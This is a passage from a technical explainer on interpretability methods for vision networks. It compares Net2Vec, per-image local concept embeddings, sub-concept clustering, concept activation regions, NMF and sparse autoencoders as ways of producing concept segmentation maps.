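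Vectors from two networks can't be compared directly, because channel 5 in one network doesn't correspond to channel 5 in another. Fong and Vedaldi instead made a table of the similarities between every pair of concepts within each network, then measured how much the tables differed between networks. They used the same method to compare the networks with WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, and Word2Vec, which learns word vectors from text. The classification vectors agreed better with both than the segmentation vectors did.

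### What the loss rewards

Fong and Vedaldi call their loss binary cross-entropy, but it uses the map values m and 1 − m directly, where cross-entropy uses their logarithms. Since the mask y is always 0 or 1, their loss is a weighted absolute error between the map and the mask, minus a constant.

Because the Net2Vec loss has no logarithm, pixels that are confidently wrong hardly affect the weights. Suppose the predicted value m at a concept pixel is 0.01. The gradient with respect to the pixel's weighted sum is proportional to 1 − m, or 0.99, with cross-entropy, but to m(1 − m), or 0.0099, with the Net2Vec loss. This prevents a wheel the annotators forgot to outline from changing the vector much, but it also means that a fit that starts badly may stay bad.

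It also makes the problem non-convex, as Mikriukov and colleagues point out. For a concept pixel with the weighted sum z, the loss is proportional to −σ(z), which curves downwards for negative z and upwards for positive z. The total loss can therefore have several local minima, and the result of training can depend on the starting weights. With cross-entropy, the corresponding term is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which curves upwards everywhere. Because z is linear in the weights, the total loss is then convex, and any local minimum is also a global minimum.

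The class weights cause a different problem. Take a group of pixels with the same activations in the layer, a fraction p of which belong to the concept. Marking them lowers the loss if αp > (1 − α)(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1 − α. Training therefore pushes the vector toward marking every pixel that is more likely than average to show the concept. For a concept that covers 30% of the image, this is close to the best rule for IoU. For one that covers 1%, it marks far too many pixels, as the following masks show.

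| Mask for a concept that covers 1% of the pixels | IoU | Net2Vec loss | Dice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | −0.0198 | 0.00 |
| Marks 1% of the pixels, half of them correctly | 0.33 | −0.0148 | 0.50 |
| Marks 20%, including the whole concept | 0.05 | −0.0179 | 0.90 |
| Marks everything | 0.01 | −0.0099 | 0.98 |
| Marks nothing | 0.00 | −0.0099 | 1.00 |
| Marks everything except the concept | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

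(Lower losses are better. The next subsection defines the Dice loss.)

The Net2Vec loss scores the mask with an IoU of 0.05 better than the one with 0.33. It also gives the same value to a map that marks everything, a map that marks nothing, and any uniform grey. Making an all-white map uniformly greyer therefore doesn't improve the loss, and the map's sigmoid values are so close to 1 that the weights barely change. This probably explains much of Net2Vec's poor result on object parts.

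### A missing minus sign

Mikriukov and colleagues reuse this loss for single images and say to minimise it, but the formula in their paper has no minus sign. Without the sign, the negative values in the Net2Vec column become positive and the 0 in the last row becomes the lowest, so the best map would be the exact opposite of the ground truth.

This is almost certainly a printing error. The formula in Fong and Vedaldi has the minus sign, and Mikriukov and colleagues report mean IoUs of 0.6 to 0.7 in most layers, which would be impossible if training had rewarded disagreement. Anyone who copies the formula will need to add the sign.

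The released Net2Vec code, mirrored on uithub, trains these vectors in the script linearprobe_pytorch.py, which is the place to check the sign before reusing the code. In any implementation, the sign is correct if a perfect mask gets a lower loss than its inverse. By default, a plotting function in the same code applies the thresholds before enlarging the grid and uses no constant term, as in the published formula.

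### Cross-entropy and Dice

Two other losses are common in later work. In the formulas below, Σ adds up all the pixels of one image.

| Loss | Formula | Convex? | Best uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net2Vec | average of −[αmy + (1 − α)(1 − m)(1 − y)] | no | all the same |
| Weighted cross-entropy | average of −[αy ln m + (1 − α)(1 − y) ln(1 − m)] | yes | grey, 0.5 |
| Dice | 1 − 2Σmy / (Σm + Σy) | no | white |

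Weighted cross-entropy gives an all-white map a very high loss, because every background pixel with a value near 1 adds a huge penalty. However, it uses the same class weights, so at a cut-off of 0.5 it also marks every pixel that is more likely than average to show the concept. Suppose that a concept covers 1% of the image and the best possible IoU is 1/3. The map should then mark pixels with a probability above 0.25, according to the rule for choosing a cut-off. The weighting turns a probability of 0.25 into a sigmoid value of 0.97, so the right cut-off is 0.97. Small concepts therefore need a cut-off tuned on held-out images even after a perfect fit.

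The Dice loss is one minus the Dice score, computed with map values instead of a yes-or-no mask. It needs no class weights and ranks the masks in the table above in the same order as IoU. It is a special case of the Tversky loss, which can penalise false alarms and missed pixels differently. An all-white map is still the best uniform one, but any map that finds part of the concept scores far better. Images without the concept can help train the vector under cross-entropy but not under the Dice loss, because their Dice loss is 1 whatever the map marks (unless the software adds a smoothing term).

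The published comparisons don't settle which loss is better. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* compared weighted cross-entropy with the Tversky loss on AlexNet and VGG16, and chose Tversky. But it selected the optimiser first, then the batch size and learning rate, and the loss last, so its large improvement over Net2Vec can't be attributed to the loss alone. Four years later, Schwalbe and colleagues used weighted cross-entropy and described the original loss as less stable. Cross-entropy seems the better default because a bad result can't come from getting stuck in a poor local minimum, but Dice is worth trying for small concepts.

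### Does the size of a person change the vector?

If a network represents the legs of distant and nearby pedestrians differently, a single vector for "leg" would fit one group badly. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* tested for this difference in AlexNet, VGG16 and the object detector Mask R-CNN, for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes.

MS COCO has no masks for body parts, but it marks the joints of many people. The study drew legs and arms as lines between joints, and feet, hands and eyes as dots at the ankles, wrists and eyes. Their width was 2.5% of the person's estimated height, or of the image height where no estimate was possible. The study estimated each person's height in pixels from the distances between joints and standard body proportions, and kept the largest estimate because a limb that points towards the camera looks too short. This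 worked for about 46% of the annotated people.

The study sorted people by their size relative to the image into "far" (20% to 38%), "middle" (38% to 71%) and "close" (71% to 133%). Each group had more than 10,000 training examples and 300 test examples of every part. The study then trained one vector on all sizes and one on each group.

The vector for all sizes did worse on small people, but by no more than expected from the coarse grid. A vector trained on only one size sometimes did worse than the vector for all sizes, even on that size. In the best layers, the cosine similarity between the vector for each size and the vector for all sizes was above 0.7, and the vector for "far" differed most. The study concludes that the networks use mostly the same representation for all sizes.

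The scores support this more clearly than the vectors do. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the vectors point in broadly similar directions but are far from identical. Interpreting that figure requires a comparison with the similarity between two vectors trained on different images of people of the *same* size. If that is also around 0.7, size makes no difference. It would also help to calculate the expected effect of the grid, for example with the ceiling from shrunken and re-enlarged masks, because that effect could hide a real weakness on small people. The study also left out people smaller than 20% of the image, which is 80 pixels in a 400-pixel image, and many distant pedestrians are smaller than that.

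The body-part vectors had sensible similarities, with hands close to arms, feet close to legs, and eyes the most different from the rest. Some of this similarity follows from how the masks were drawn, since a dot at the ankle lies at the end of the line for the leg.

The study also tried larger kernels, which cover several neighbouring activation pixels instead of one. They helped somewhat but rarely changed which layer was best, and vectors from kernels of different shapes can't be compared. The 1×1 kernel is the better choice for most purposes.

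The study's most influential change was to drop the activation thresholds. Each threshold marks the top 0.5% of a channel's values, and finding it exactly means storing activations for the whole dataset, which was infeasible for large networks. A running estimate needs less memory but still takes an extra pass over the data. Training the vectors on raw activations instead didn't change test performance. Mikriukov et al. and Schwalbe et al. also leave out the thresholds.

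### A procedure that works

| Source | Optimiser | Batch size | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.0001 | 64 | 30 | Net2Vec |
| *Verification of Size Invariance* | Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 8 | at most 5 | Tversky (Dice) |
| Schwalbe and colleagues | AdamW | 256 | 20 or 30 | weighted cross-entropy |

The following steps are based on the 2025 settings in the last row.

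1. Collect at least 50 training images with masks, the number Schwalbe and colleagues used for each Pascal VOC concept, and keep separate images for tuning and testing. Add images without the concept if the vector will have to cope with them.
2. Run the network once and store the raw activation maps. Scale the maps and masks to 80×80, or larger for small concepts.
3. Set up a 1×1 convolution with one output, and start all its weights at zero.
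4. Use weighted cross-entropy. In PyTorch, this is BCEWithLogitsLoss with pos_weight set to the number of background pixels divided by the number of concept pixels.
5. Train with AdamW for 20 to 30 epochs, and continue if the loss is still falling.
6. Choose the cut-off on the tuning images, and report the score on the test images.

The vector has only a few hundred weights and each image supplies hundreds of activation pixels, so even fifty images give many more samples than weights. Schwalbe and colleagues calculate a ratio of at least five to one. This ratio overstates the evidence, because neighbouring activation pixels are nearly identical. In Net2Vec, 50 images gave about 8,000 activation pixels for 256 weights, but vectors trained on that many images still overfitted. A few hundred images are safer when they are available.

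Epochs are a poor measure of how long to train, because the number of steps in an epoch depends on the dataset and batch size. With 50 images and a batch size of 256, an epoch is one step, so 20 epochs change the weights only 20 times. With 10,000 images and a batch size of 8, an epoch is 1,250 steps. Adam and AdamW change a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 20 steps at 0.001 move it by about 0.02, which may be far too little. For small datasets, it makes sense to use a higher learning rate or several hundred steps. Mikriukov and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for 50 steps on single images.

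The bias term, a constant added to the weighted sum, is optional. Doubling all the activations in an image leaves the mask unchanged if there is no bias. Including a bias allows inactive positions to be classified as background, and is usually worthwhile because the bias doesn't affect cosine similarities between vectors.

A fit has probably failed if it shows one of these signs:

- **The loss stays at its starting value.** With zero weights and the PyTorch loss above, this is close to 1.4 for small concepts. The learning rate is probably too low.
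- **Recall is near 1 and the IoU is close to the concept's share of the image.** The mask is nearly all white. Raise the cut-off first, and retrain if that doesn't help.
- **The IoU is exactly 0 on many images.** Check whether their masks vanished during scaling.
- **The IoU on the training images is below that of the best single channel.** The weights could have copied that channel, so the cause is the training or the cut-off rather than the network.
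- **The score is high on the training images and much lower on the tuning images.** The vector has overfitted and needs more images.
- **Two runs on the same images give vectors that point in different directions.** With cross-entropy, this usually means that training stopped too early.

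## Training one vector per image, and the choice between local and global

A global vector has to separate every example of a concept from every background with a single list of weights. Mikriukov and colleagues instead fit a separate vector, called a local concept embedding (LoCE), to each image. A local vector for "car" only has to separate the cars in one photograph from the rest of that photograph. The researchers then study how these vectors vary between images, and average groups of them to get vectors that work on new images.

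### How a single vector can fail

Suppose a layer has two channels. Near cars activate the first, distant cars activate the second, and the background activates both moderately.

| Activation pixel | Values | Weighted sum with (1, −1) | Weighted sum with (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near car | (3, 0) | 3 | −3 |
| Distant car | (0, 3) | −3 | 3 |
| Background | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0 |

Because only positive sums count, the vector (1, −1) marks only the car in a photograph of a near car, and (−1, 1) marks only the car in a photograph of a distant one. Their mean, (0, 0), marks nothing in either photograph.

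No other single vector would work either, even with a bias b. The background lies exactly halfway between the two kinds of car, so its weighted sum is the average of theirs:

1.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + b = ½ [(3w₁ + b) + (3w₂ + b)]

If both cars get a positive value, the background does too. We can solve this by keeping both vectors and marking a pixel when either gives a positive sum.

The outcome changes if the layer also has a third channel that is 1 on any car and 0 on the background. Suitable local vectors are then (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), whose mean is (0, 0, 1). Averaging cancels the weights that depend on distance and keeps the weight that both kinds of car share. So a concept can have distinct sub-concepts and still have a good global vector. This may be why *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* found that one vector for a body part worked almost as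 well as separate vectors for near and distant people.

Averaging works worst for rare sub-concepts. With nine near cars and one distant car in the two-channel layer, the mean vector is (0.8, −0.8), which detects all the near cars but misses the distant one.

Training global vectors on random subsets of the images wouldn't recover the rare cases. Mikriukov and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 100 images show a sub-concept, the chance that a random sample of 10 includes at least seven of them is less than one in a million. This is why they train each vector on a single image.

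### Fitting a vector to one image

The fit is the same as for Net2Vec, but uses only one image and its mask. The loss is also the same, except that its class weights come from the concept's share of that image instead of its average share over the dataset. Mikriukov and colleagues run the AdamW optimiser for 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

Because this loss isn't convex, the starting weights matter. The researchers compared four ways of setting them on 950 samples from COCO: all ones, random values between 0 and 1, random values from a normal distribution, and all zeros. Starting at zero doesn't stall training, because the sigmoid's gradient is largest at an input of 0, where its output is 0.5. The table gives the share of fits that ended with an IoU of 0, averaged over the tested layers of each network.

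| Network | Ones | Uniform, 0 to 1 | Normal | Zeros | Range over layers, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| DETR | 43.2% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| EfficientNet | 7.0% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% to 4.5% |
| ViT | 8.3% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 4.4% | 1.2% to 10.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 9.4% | 6.3% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0.4% to 22.2% |
| SWIN | 33.9% | 34.8% | 28.5% | 37.1% | 6.7% to 96.7% |

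Starting from zeros works best on average in every network except SWIN. In SWIN's third tested layer, 48% of the fits that started from zeros failed, compared with 18% of those that started from normal random weights.

Counting a fit as a failure only when its IoU is exactly 0 misses other bad fits. In one late YOLOv5 layer, starting from ones produced no failures, but the mean IoU was 0.16, compared with 0.62 from zeros. The maps were probably almost entirely white, which gives a small positive IoU. Mikriukov and colleagues write that the mean IoUs differ little between starts, but that is clearly not true of this layer or of several layers in DETR. It is safer to compare the IoU with that of an all-white mask as well as with 0.

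Weighted cross-entropy would remove the risk of getting stuck in a poor local minimum, and Schwalbe and colleagues use it for local vectors too. But if a vector separates the object perfectly, scaling it up always lowers the cross-entropy further, so its length depends on how long the training ran. Scaling all local vectors to length 1 before comparing or averaging them prevents the longest ones from dominating.

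### From local vectors to sub-concepts

To find sub-concepts, Mikriukov and colleagues cluster the local vectors.

1. Start with every local vector as its own cluster.
2. Merge the two clusters whose union increases the variance within clusters least (Ward's method), and repeat until one cluster remains. The order of the merges forms a tree.
3. Cut the tree into groups.
4. Average the vectors in each group.

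The mean of one group is a sub-concept vector, or SGloCE. The mean of all the local vectors for a concept is the averaged vector, or GloCE. Unlike a local vector, both are meant for use on new images.

For a single concept, the researchers choose where to cut the tree by hand. For a mixture of concepts, they go down the tree from the top and stop at a group when more than 80% of its vectors belong to one concept or when it holds less than 5% of the vectors. They also compress the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together, and fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the compressed vectors. This gives a useful picture, but the compression distorts distances, so the tree is the better basis for the sub-concept vectors.

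### Near and distant cars, and other findings

In the two object detectors, DETR and YOLOv5, Mikriukov and colleagues found separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, they found only the near and middle-distance groups. They suggest this is because classifiers are trained mostly on large objects and have coarse grids in their deeper layers.

Cutting the tree lower would give more groups, so their number is not a finding in itself. A distant car may also cover only one or two grid positions, so its vector could differ from that of a near car because it was fitted to less data. A stronger test would apply each sub-concept vector to new images. If the network represents distance separately, the "near" vector should do better on near cars and the "distant" vector on distant ones.

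The groups sometimes reflect the concept's surroundings as well as the concept itself. For example, vectors for "person" formed groups for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing, which differ in pose, clothing and setting.

#### Buses, trucks and cars

Double labels explain only part of the overlap between "car", "bus" and "truck". Another cause is that COCO's "truck" covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, so some trucks resemble cars and others resemble buses. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest splitting the category.

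They measure the separation of a concept as follows:

separation = (smallest distance from any of its vectors to a vector of another concept) / (average distance between its own vectors)

In DETR's second encoder layer, the separation is 0.11 for "bus" and "truck", 0.14 for "car" and 0.73 for "zebra". The ranking looks plausible, but the measure is fragile because its numerator depends on a single pair of vectors. One vehicle with the same mask under two labels is enough to bring the separation close to 0, even if the other vehicles are easy to tell apart.

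An alternative measure is the share of a concept's vectors whose nearest neighbor belongs to another concept. A single double label hardly affects this share, but the number of examples does. The researchers note that "car" vectors may lie close to "truck" vectors partly because "car" has so many examples. Removing double labels and sampling the same number of vectors per concept would make either measure more reliable.

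#### Outliers

To find unusual images, Mikriukov and colleagues sum the distances from each vector to all the other vectors of its concept. The images with the largest sums included a capybara whose mask covered only the outline, a "person" who was just a hand, blurred cats, and a cat and a dog together on a sofa. Some of these are annotation errors and others are difficult photographs, and someone has to look at the images to tell them apart. The researchers leave open whether the network also performs badly on these images.

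#### Image retrieval

Searching for the nearest vectors finds images with a similar object in a similar setting. For a cat next to a monitor, the search returned other cats next to monitors or laptops, and for a surfer, it returned other scenes with surfing and water. For baseball players, it also returned skiers, which suggests that the vectors captured sport more than the stadium.

To measure this, Mikriukov and colleagues used each of 3,212 local vectors as a query and checked whether the five nearest vectors belonged to the same concept. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if they always do. The highest score was 0.73, in DETR's second encoder layer, and the highest for SWIN was 0.70. Searching a collection this way requires a mask for every image in it. The researchers report no comparison with a simpler method, such as averaging the activation pixels inside the mask, so the benefit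 of fitting vectors for retrieval is unclear.

In DETR's last encoder layer, the retrieval score was 0.39. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that this layer contributes less to encoding concepts. But Net2Vec scored slightly higher in the last layer (IoU 0.59) than in the second (0.56). More likely, the last layer still contains the concepts, but vectors fitted to different images use different parts of the available evidence. The averaged vector also did worse there, which fits this explanation.

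### How the maps compare

Mikriukov and colleagues compared six kinds of map on COCO. Net2Vec-16 is the version with 16 non-zero weights. The numbers are mean IoUs over 19 concepts.

| Network and layer | Local | Sub-concept | Net2Vec | Averaged | Net2Vec-16 | Single channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, middle | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| YOLOv5, last | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
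| MobileNetV3, middle | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| MobileNetV3, last | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| EfficientNet, middle | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| EfficientNet, last | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| DETR, middle | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| DETR, last | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ViT, middle | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
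| ViT, last | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| SWIN, deep | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| SWIN, last | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Average of all 17 tested layers | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

(The last row also includes a deep layer from each of the first five networks.)

Sub-concept vectors score higher than Net2Vec in 13 of the 17 layers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the table uses the "best matching" sub-concept vector. If the match was based on IoU, the vector for each image was chosen using the ground truth, and choosing from several vectors would raise the score even if the groups were arbitrary. A new image without a mask would need a different selection rule. Comparing the result with the same number of random groups would show how much the sub-concepts themselves contribute.

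The fixed cut-off of 0.5, already noted as risky for averaged vectors, may also put both them and the single channels at a disadvantage. For single channels, the researchers replaced Network Dissection's threshold with the same rule, so a channel marks every pixel where its value is positive, which in some layers is probably most of the image. The table is therefore weak evidence that averaging is a bad way to make a global vector.

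Schwalbe and colleagues later got a different result. They tested seven networks on Pascal VOC and ImageNet-S and reported the following mean IoUs and standard deviations.

| Layer | Averaged | Net2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.27 ± 0.26 | 0.23 ± 0.23 |
| Middle | 0.40 ± 0.27 | 0.38 ± 0.26 |
| Late | 0.48 ± 0.25 | 0.45 ± 0.26 |

The standard deviations measure how much the scores vary between concepts and networks, not how uncertain the means are. If each late-layer mean covers all 70 concepts in all seven networks, it averages 490 scores. Treating those scores as independent gives a standard error of about 0.016 for the difference between the means, so 0.03 would be about two standard errors. The real uncertainty is larger because the same concepts recur in every network, but comparing the methods on each concept would reduce it. Without those paired differences, the results show that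 the two methods were roughly level, unlike on COCO, where the gap was 0.16.

The choice of layers can't explain much of the change, because the late layers of DETR, ViT, SWIN and EfficientNet were the same in both studies. The loss was different, and so were the images, which had fewer small objects than those in COCO. Net2Vec may also have been trained for too few steps in the later study, although Schwalbe and colleagues report that more epochs didn't change the tendency. Running both methods on COCO with cross-entropy and a tuned cut-off would help separate these explanations.

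### The fitted-image problem

The high scores of local vectors are not comparable with the rest of the table. Mikriukov and colleagues score each local vector on the image they fitted it to. A global vector has to work on many images at once, and its usual test is on images that played no part in the training. (They don't describe a separate test set for the global vectors, so these may have had some advantage too. Schwalbe and colleagues did use separate images.)

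A local vector can often fit its image whether or not the layer represents the concept. Suppose an image has just two activation pixels, (2, 1) and (1, 2).

| Mask to fit | A vector that fits it | Weighted sums |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first pixel | (1, −1) | 1 and −1 |
| Only the second pixel | (−1, 1) | −1 and 1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 3 and 3 |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | −3 and −3 |

If an image has no more activation pixels than channels, and no activation pixel is a weighted sum of the others, then every possible mask has a vector that reproduces it. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that even with twice as many points as weights, a linear rule can produce half of all labellings, if the points are in general position. Enlarging the grid to 100×100 doesn't help, because the added values are only mixtures of the original ones.

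Many of the tested layers fall in this range. For an image 224 pixels wide, EfficientNet's last tested layer has 49 activation pixels and 320 channels, and a standard ViT has 196 activation pixels and 768 channels. Schwalbe and colleagues report at least 256 activation pixels per image and typically up to 500 weights, so a local vector may have about half as many examples as weights. YOLOv5's middle layer is less of a concern because it has about 1,600 activation pixels for an image 640 pixels wide and 256 channels.

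Mikriukov and colleagues argue that a linear model is too simple to overfit the few activation pixels of one image, so early stopping is unnecessary. This argument is good when there are many more activation pixels than weights, but it doesn't hold when there are fewer. Schwalbe and colleagues, who include Mikriukov, treat the "local overfitting" of single-image vectors as useful because it captures how the examples differ.

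The argument has some practical support. Neighbouring activation pixels are nearly identical, so separating them requires large weights, and 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 can change each weight by only about 5. The optimiser may be unable to reach many of the masks that are possible in theory. The vectors also group cars by distance, which suggests that they contain more than noise. But a vector fitted to an arbitrary patch of a street photograph would still be built from the street's activations, so it might also group with other street scenes.

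A control experiment can settle how much of the score comes from this freedom to fit. Neither study reports one.

1. Fit a local vector to the true mask and record its IoU.
2. Move the mask to a random position in the same image, where it overlaps neither the original object nor another example of the concept.
3. Fit a new vector to the moved mask, with the same loss, starting weights and number of steps, and record its IoU with the moved mask.
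4. Repeat this for about ten positions and compare the average with the original score.

If the true mask scores 0.70, we learn almost nothing about the concept when the moved masks score 0.65, but a score of 0.25 for the moved masks shows that the layer separates the object from its surroundings. For objects that fill most of the image, masks from other images can replace the moved ones. Masks of scattered random pixels are a poor substitute because an enlarged grid is too smooth to reproduce them, and their low scores would make the true mask look better than it should.

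A layer could pass this test without representing "car", because one that responds to edges or colours might separate a red car from a grey road equally well. Evidence that the layer represents the concept comes from testing the vector on other images. For instance, one can average the local vectors from half of a group of images and score the average on the other half.

The scores of local vectors aren't a reliable upper limit for averaged and sub-concept vectors, although Mikriukov and colleagues describe them as one. For animals in EfficientNet's last layer, local vectors reached an IoU of 0.58, sub-concept vectors 0.63 and Net2Vec 0.64. The local fits could have produced any of the global vectors, so they would have scored at least as high if they had found the highest possible IoU on each image. They must have missed better solutions because they stopped too early, got stuck, or minimized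 a loss that doesn't always favor the mask with the highest IoU.

### What the background does to a local vector

A local vector describes how an object differs from its surroundings in one photograph. Mikriukov and colleagues give the example of a cat on a fluffy sofa. The features that distinguish the cat depend on what else is in the picture, and if a dog is also there, fur is no longer enough to identify the cat. Two photographs of the same cat could therefore produce quite different vectors.

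Schwalbe and colleagues tested this by pasting the same objects onto new backgrounds and fitting the vectors again. The local vectors changed much more than the global ones, but most of the difference disappeared when the local vectors were averaged. Sensitivity to background helps in finding similar scenes or unusual combinations, but it is a problem for claims about sub-concepts, because "distant car" might partly mean "car surrounded by a lot of road".

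Noise in the image also changes the vectors. Mikriukov and colleagues compared vectors from clean and noisy versions of 950 images by their correlation, which is 1 if the pattern of weights stays the same. With random noise at 1% of the maximum pixel value, the average correlation was at least 0.95 in every network except SWIN. At 10%, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. They call this robust, but a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. When two images of a concept have different vectors, a useful check is whether two slightly noisy copies of the same image differ as much.

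To reduce the influence of the background, Mikriukov and colleagues propose, but did not test, pasting one object onto many backgrounds and fitting a single vector to all the resulting images. The vector would still be specific to one object, but it would have to rely on features that distinguish the object from any background. It would also be fitted to far more activation pixels, which would ease the fitted-image problem.

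### Concept activation regions

Another way to handle the three-point example is to drop the flat boundary. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) represents a concept as a region of the activation space, which can be curved or consist of separate parts. It uses a support vector machine, a classifier that compares a new point with stored examples.

A simplified version solves the example with near and distant cars. The similarity of two points is e^(−d²/4.5), where d is the distance between them. It is 1 for identical points, 0.37 between either car and the background, and 0.02 between the two cars. A point's score is the sum of its similarities to the two cars, minus its similarity to the background. Each car gets 1 + 0.02 − 0.37 = 0.65, and the background gets 0.37 + 0.37 − 1 = −0.26. A cut-off at 0 separates the cars from the background, with no need to find the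 sub-concepts first.

*Concept Activation Regions* reports that regions capture the spread of a concept's examples better than single vectors do, and that the resulting explanations agree better with human annotations. The method compares activations only by the distances between them, so rotating all the activations leaves the result unchanged. The published version classifies whole examples, so making a map would require training and applying the classifier on activation pixels. The paper's results don't show how good such maps would be.

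Mikriukov and colleagues object that regions still assume a strict boundary, which fails where "car" and "truck" overlap. The objection applies if training uses trucks as negative examples of "car", but if each concept is trained only against its background, the two regions can overlap. A more serious drawback is that regions lose both advantages of a linear map. A good score is weaker evidence about the layer, and there are no concept vectors to compare.

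### Which one to use

| Choice | Use on new images | Sub-concepts | Influence of one image's background | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global vector | yes | merged | small | one fit over all images |
| Local vector | no | kept | large | one fit per image, similar in total |
| Averaged vector | yes | merged | mostly averaged out | the local fits |
| Sub-concept vectors | yes, with a rule for choosing | kept as groups | shared backgrounds remain | the local fits and clustering |
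| Region | yes | covered but not named | depends on the examples | stored examples and slower scoring |

Clustering is the only step that needs a lot of compute and memory on large datasets, because it compares every pair of vectors. The 3,212 vectors in the COCO experiments form about 5 million pairs, but 100,000 vectors would form 5 billion, and storing their distances at 8 bytes each would take about 40 gigabytes of memory. Clustering a random sample avoids this but may miss rare groups.

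A global vector scored on new images is the best way to find out whether a layer encodes a concept in general. Averaging the local vectors is a reasonable alternative if they already exist, but the averaged vector needs its own cut-off, tuned on held-out images. Local vectors are more useful for examining the dataset, for example to find bad masks, double labels and unusual scenes. These uses don't depend on how well a vector works on other images, and a person can check the results by eye.

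Sub-concept vectors are worth the extra work when a global vector fails on a recognisable group of images. To use them without a mask, one can compute a map with each vector and keep the highest value at every pixel. Each extra vector adds false positives, so the cut-off has to be tuned for all the vectors together. The extra vectors are justified only if the combined map beats the global vector's map on new images.

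It often makes sense to start with a global vector and fit local ones only to the images it segments badly. If the local vectors clearly beat the moved-mask control and their average works on similar new images, the layer probably represents the concept differently in those images. If they do no better than the control, the layer may not separate the object from its surroundings at all, and a finer grid or another layer is worth trying next.

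## Obtaining concept maps without annotated masks

All the learned vectors described so far need masks for both training and scoring. Masks take a lot of work to make, and they limit the search to concepts someone thought to annotate. Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders instead look for recurring patterns in the activations, and image–text models such as CLIP can turn any word into a concept vector. These methods need masks only to check the finished maps.

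### Factorising the activations

Suppose we stack the activation pixels of many images into a matrix A, with one row per activation pixel and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates A by the product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ UWᵀ, where U and W minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² and contain no negative numbers

Each column of W is a direction with one entry per channel. Each row of U lists how much of each direction goes into one activation pixel. Putting the entries of one column of U back in their grid positions gives the corresponding direction's map for every image.

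Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, compared several factorisation methods in a framework called ICE. NMF was best at both preserving the network's behaviour and producing directions that people found meaningful. The user has to choose the number of directions. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, note that earlier studies chose 10 or 25 somewhat arbitrarily.

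An NMF direction doesn't work quite like a concept vector, because the values in U are not dot products. With the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the activation pixel (3, 1) equals 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), while (3, 3) equals 0 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1). The map for (1, 0) therefore has the values 2 and 0 at these positions, although the dot product with (1, 0) is 3 at both. The map for one direction depends on all the others, so using 11 directions instead of 10 can change every map.

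*CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, factorises the activations of image crops after averaging them over all grid positions. The averaging discards location, so the method recovers it by calculating which image pixels most affect a direction's coefficient. The result is closer to a saliency map than to a concept segmentation. Factorising the activations at individual grid positions is a more direct way to get maps for comparison with masks.

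Fel and colleagues object that ICE can treat grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. The equation uses the same directions at every position, so it does not require this separation, but it could still happen if the layer's activations vary with position.

CRAFT can also look for sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for a direction and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. When participants saw a crop and chose between the original group and the narrower one, about 75% of answers favoured the narrower group. This suggests that the narrower groups are more coherent, but the experiment doesn't test where the concept is in the image.

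NMF requires non-negative activations, such as those after ReLU. For transformer token activations, which can be negative, *semi-NMF* keeps U non-negative but allows negative values in W.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder usually finds many more directions than the layer has channels. It rewrites an activation pixel x as a long list of mostly zero features, f, and then reconstructs x from that list. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the standard form:

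h = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc

f = ReLU(h)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

For a layer with d channels and an autoencoder with n features, W_enc has n rows and d columns, and W_dec has d rows and n columns. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants b_enc and b_dec to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes features towards zero. A higher λ leaves fewer features active.

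Computing feature i at every grid position gives its map. If eᵢ is row i of W_enc and bᵢ is entry i of b_enc, then

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·(x − b_dec) + bᵢ)

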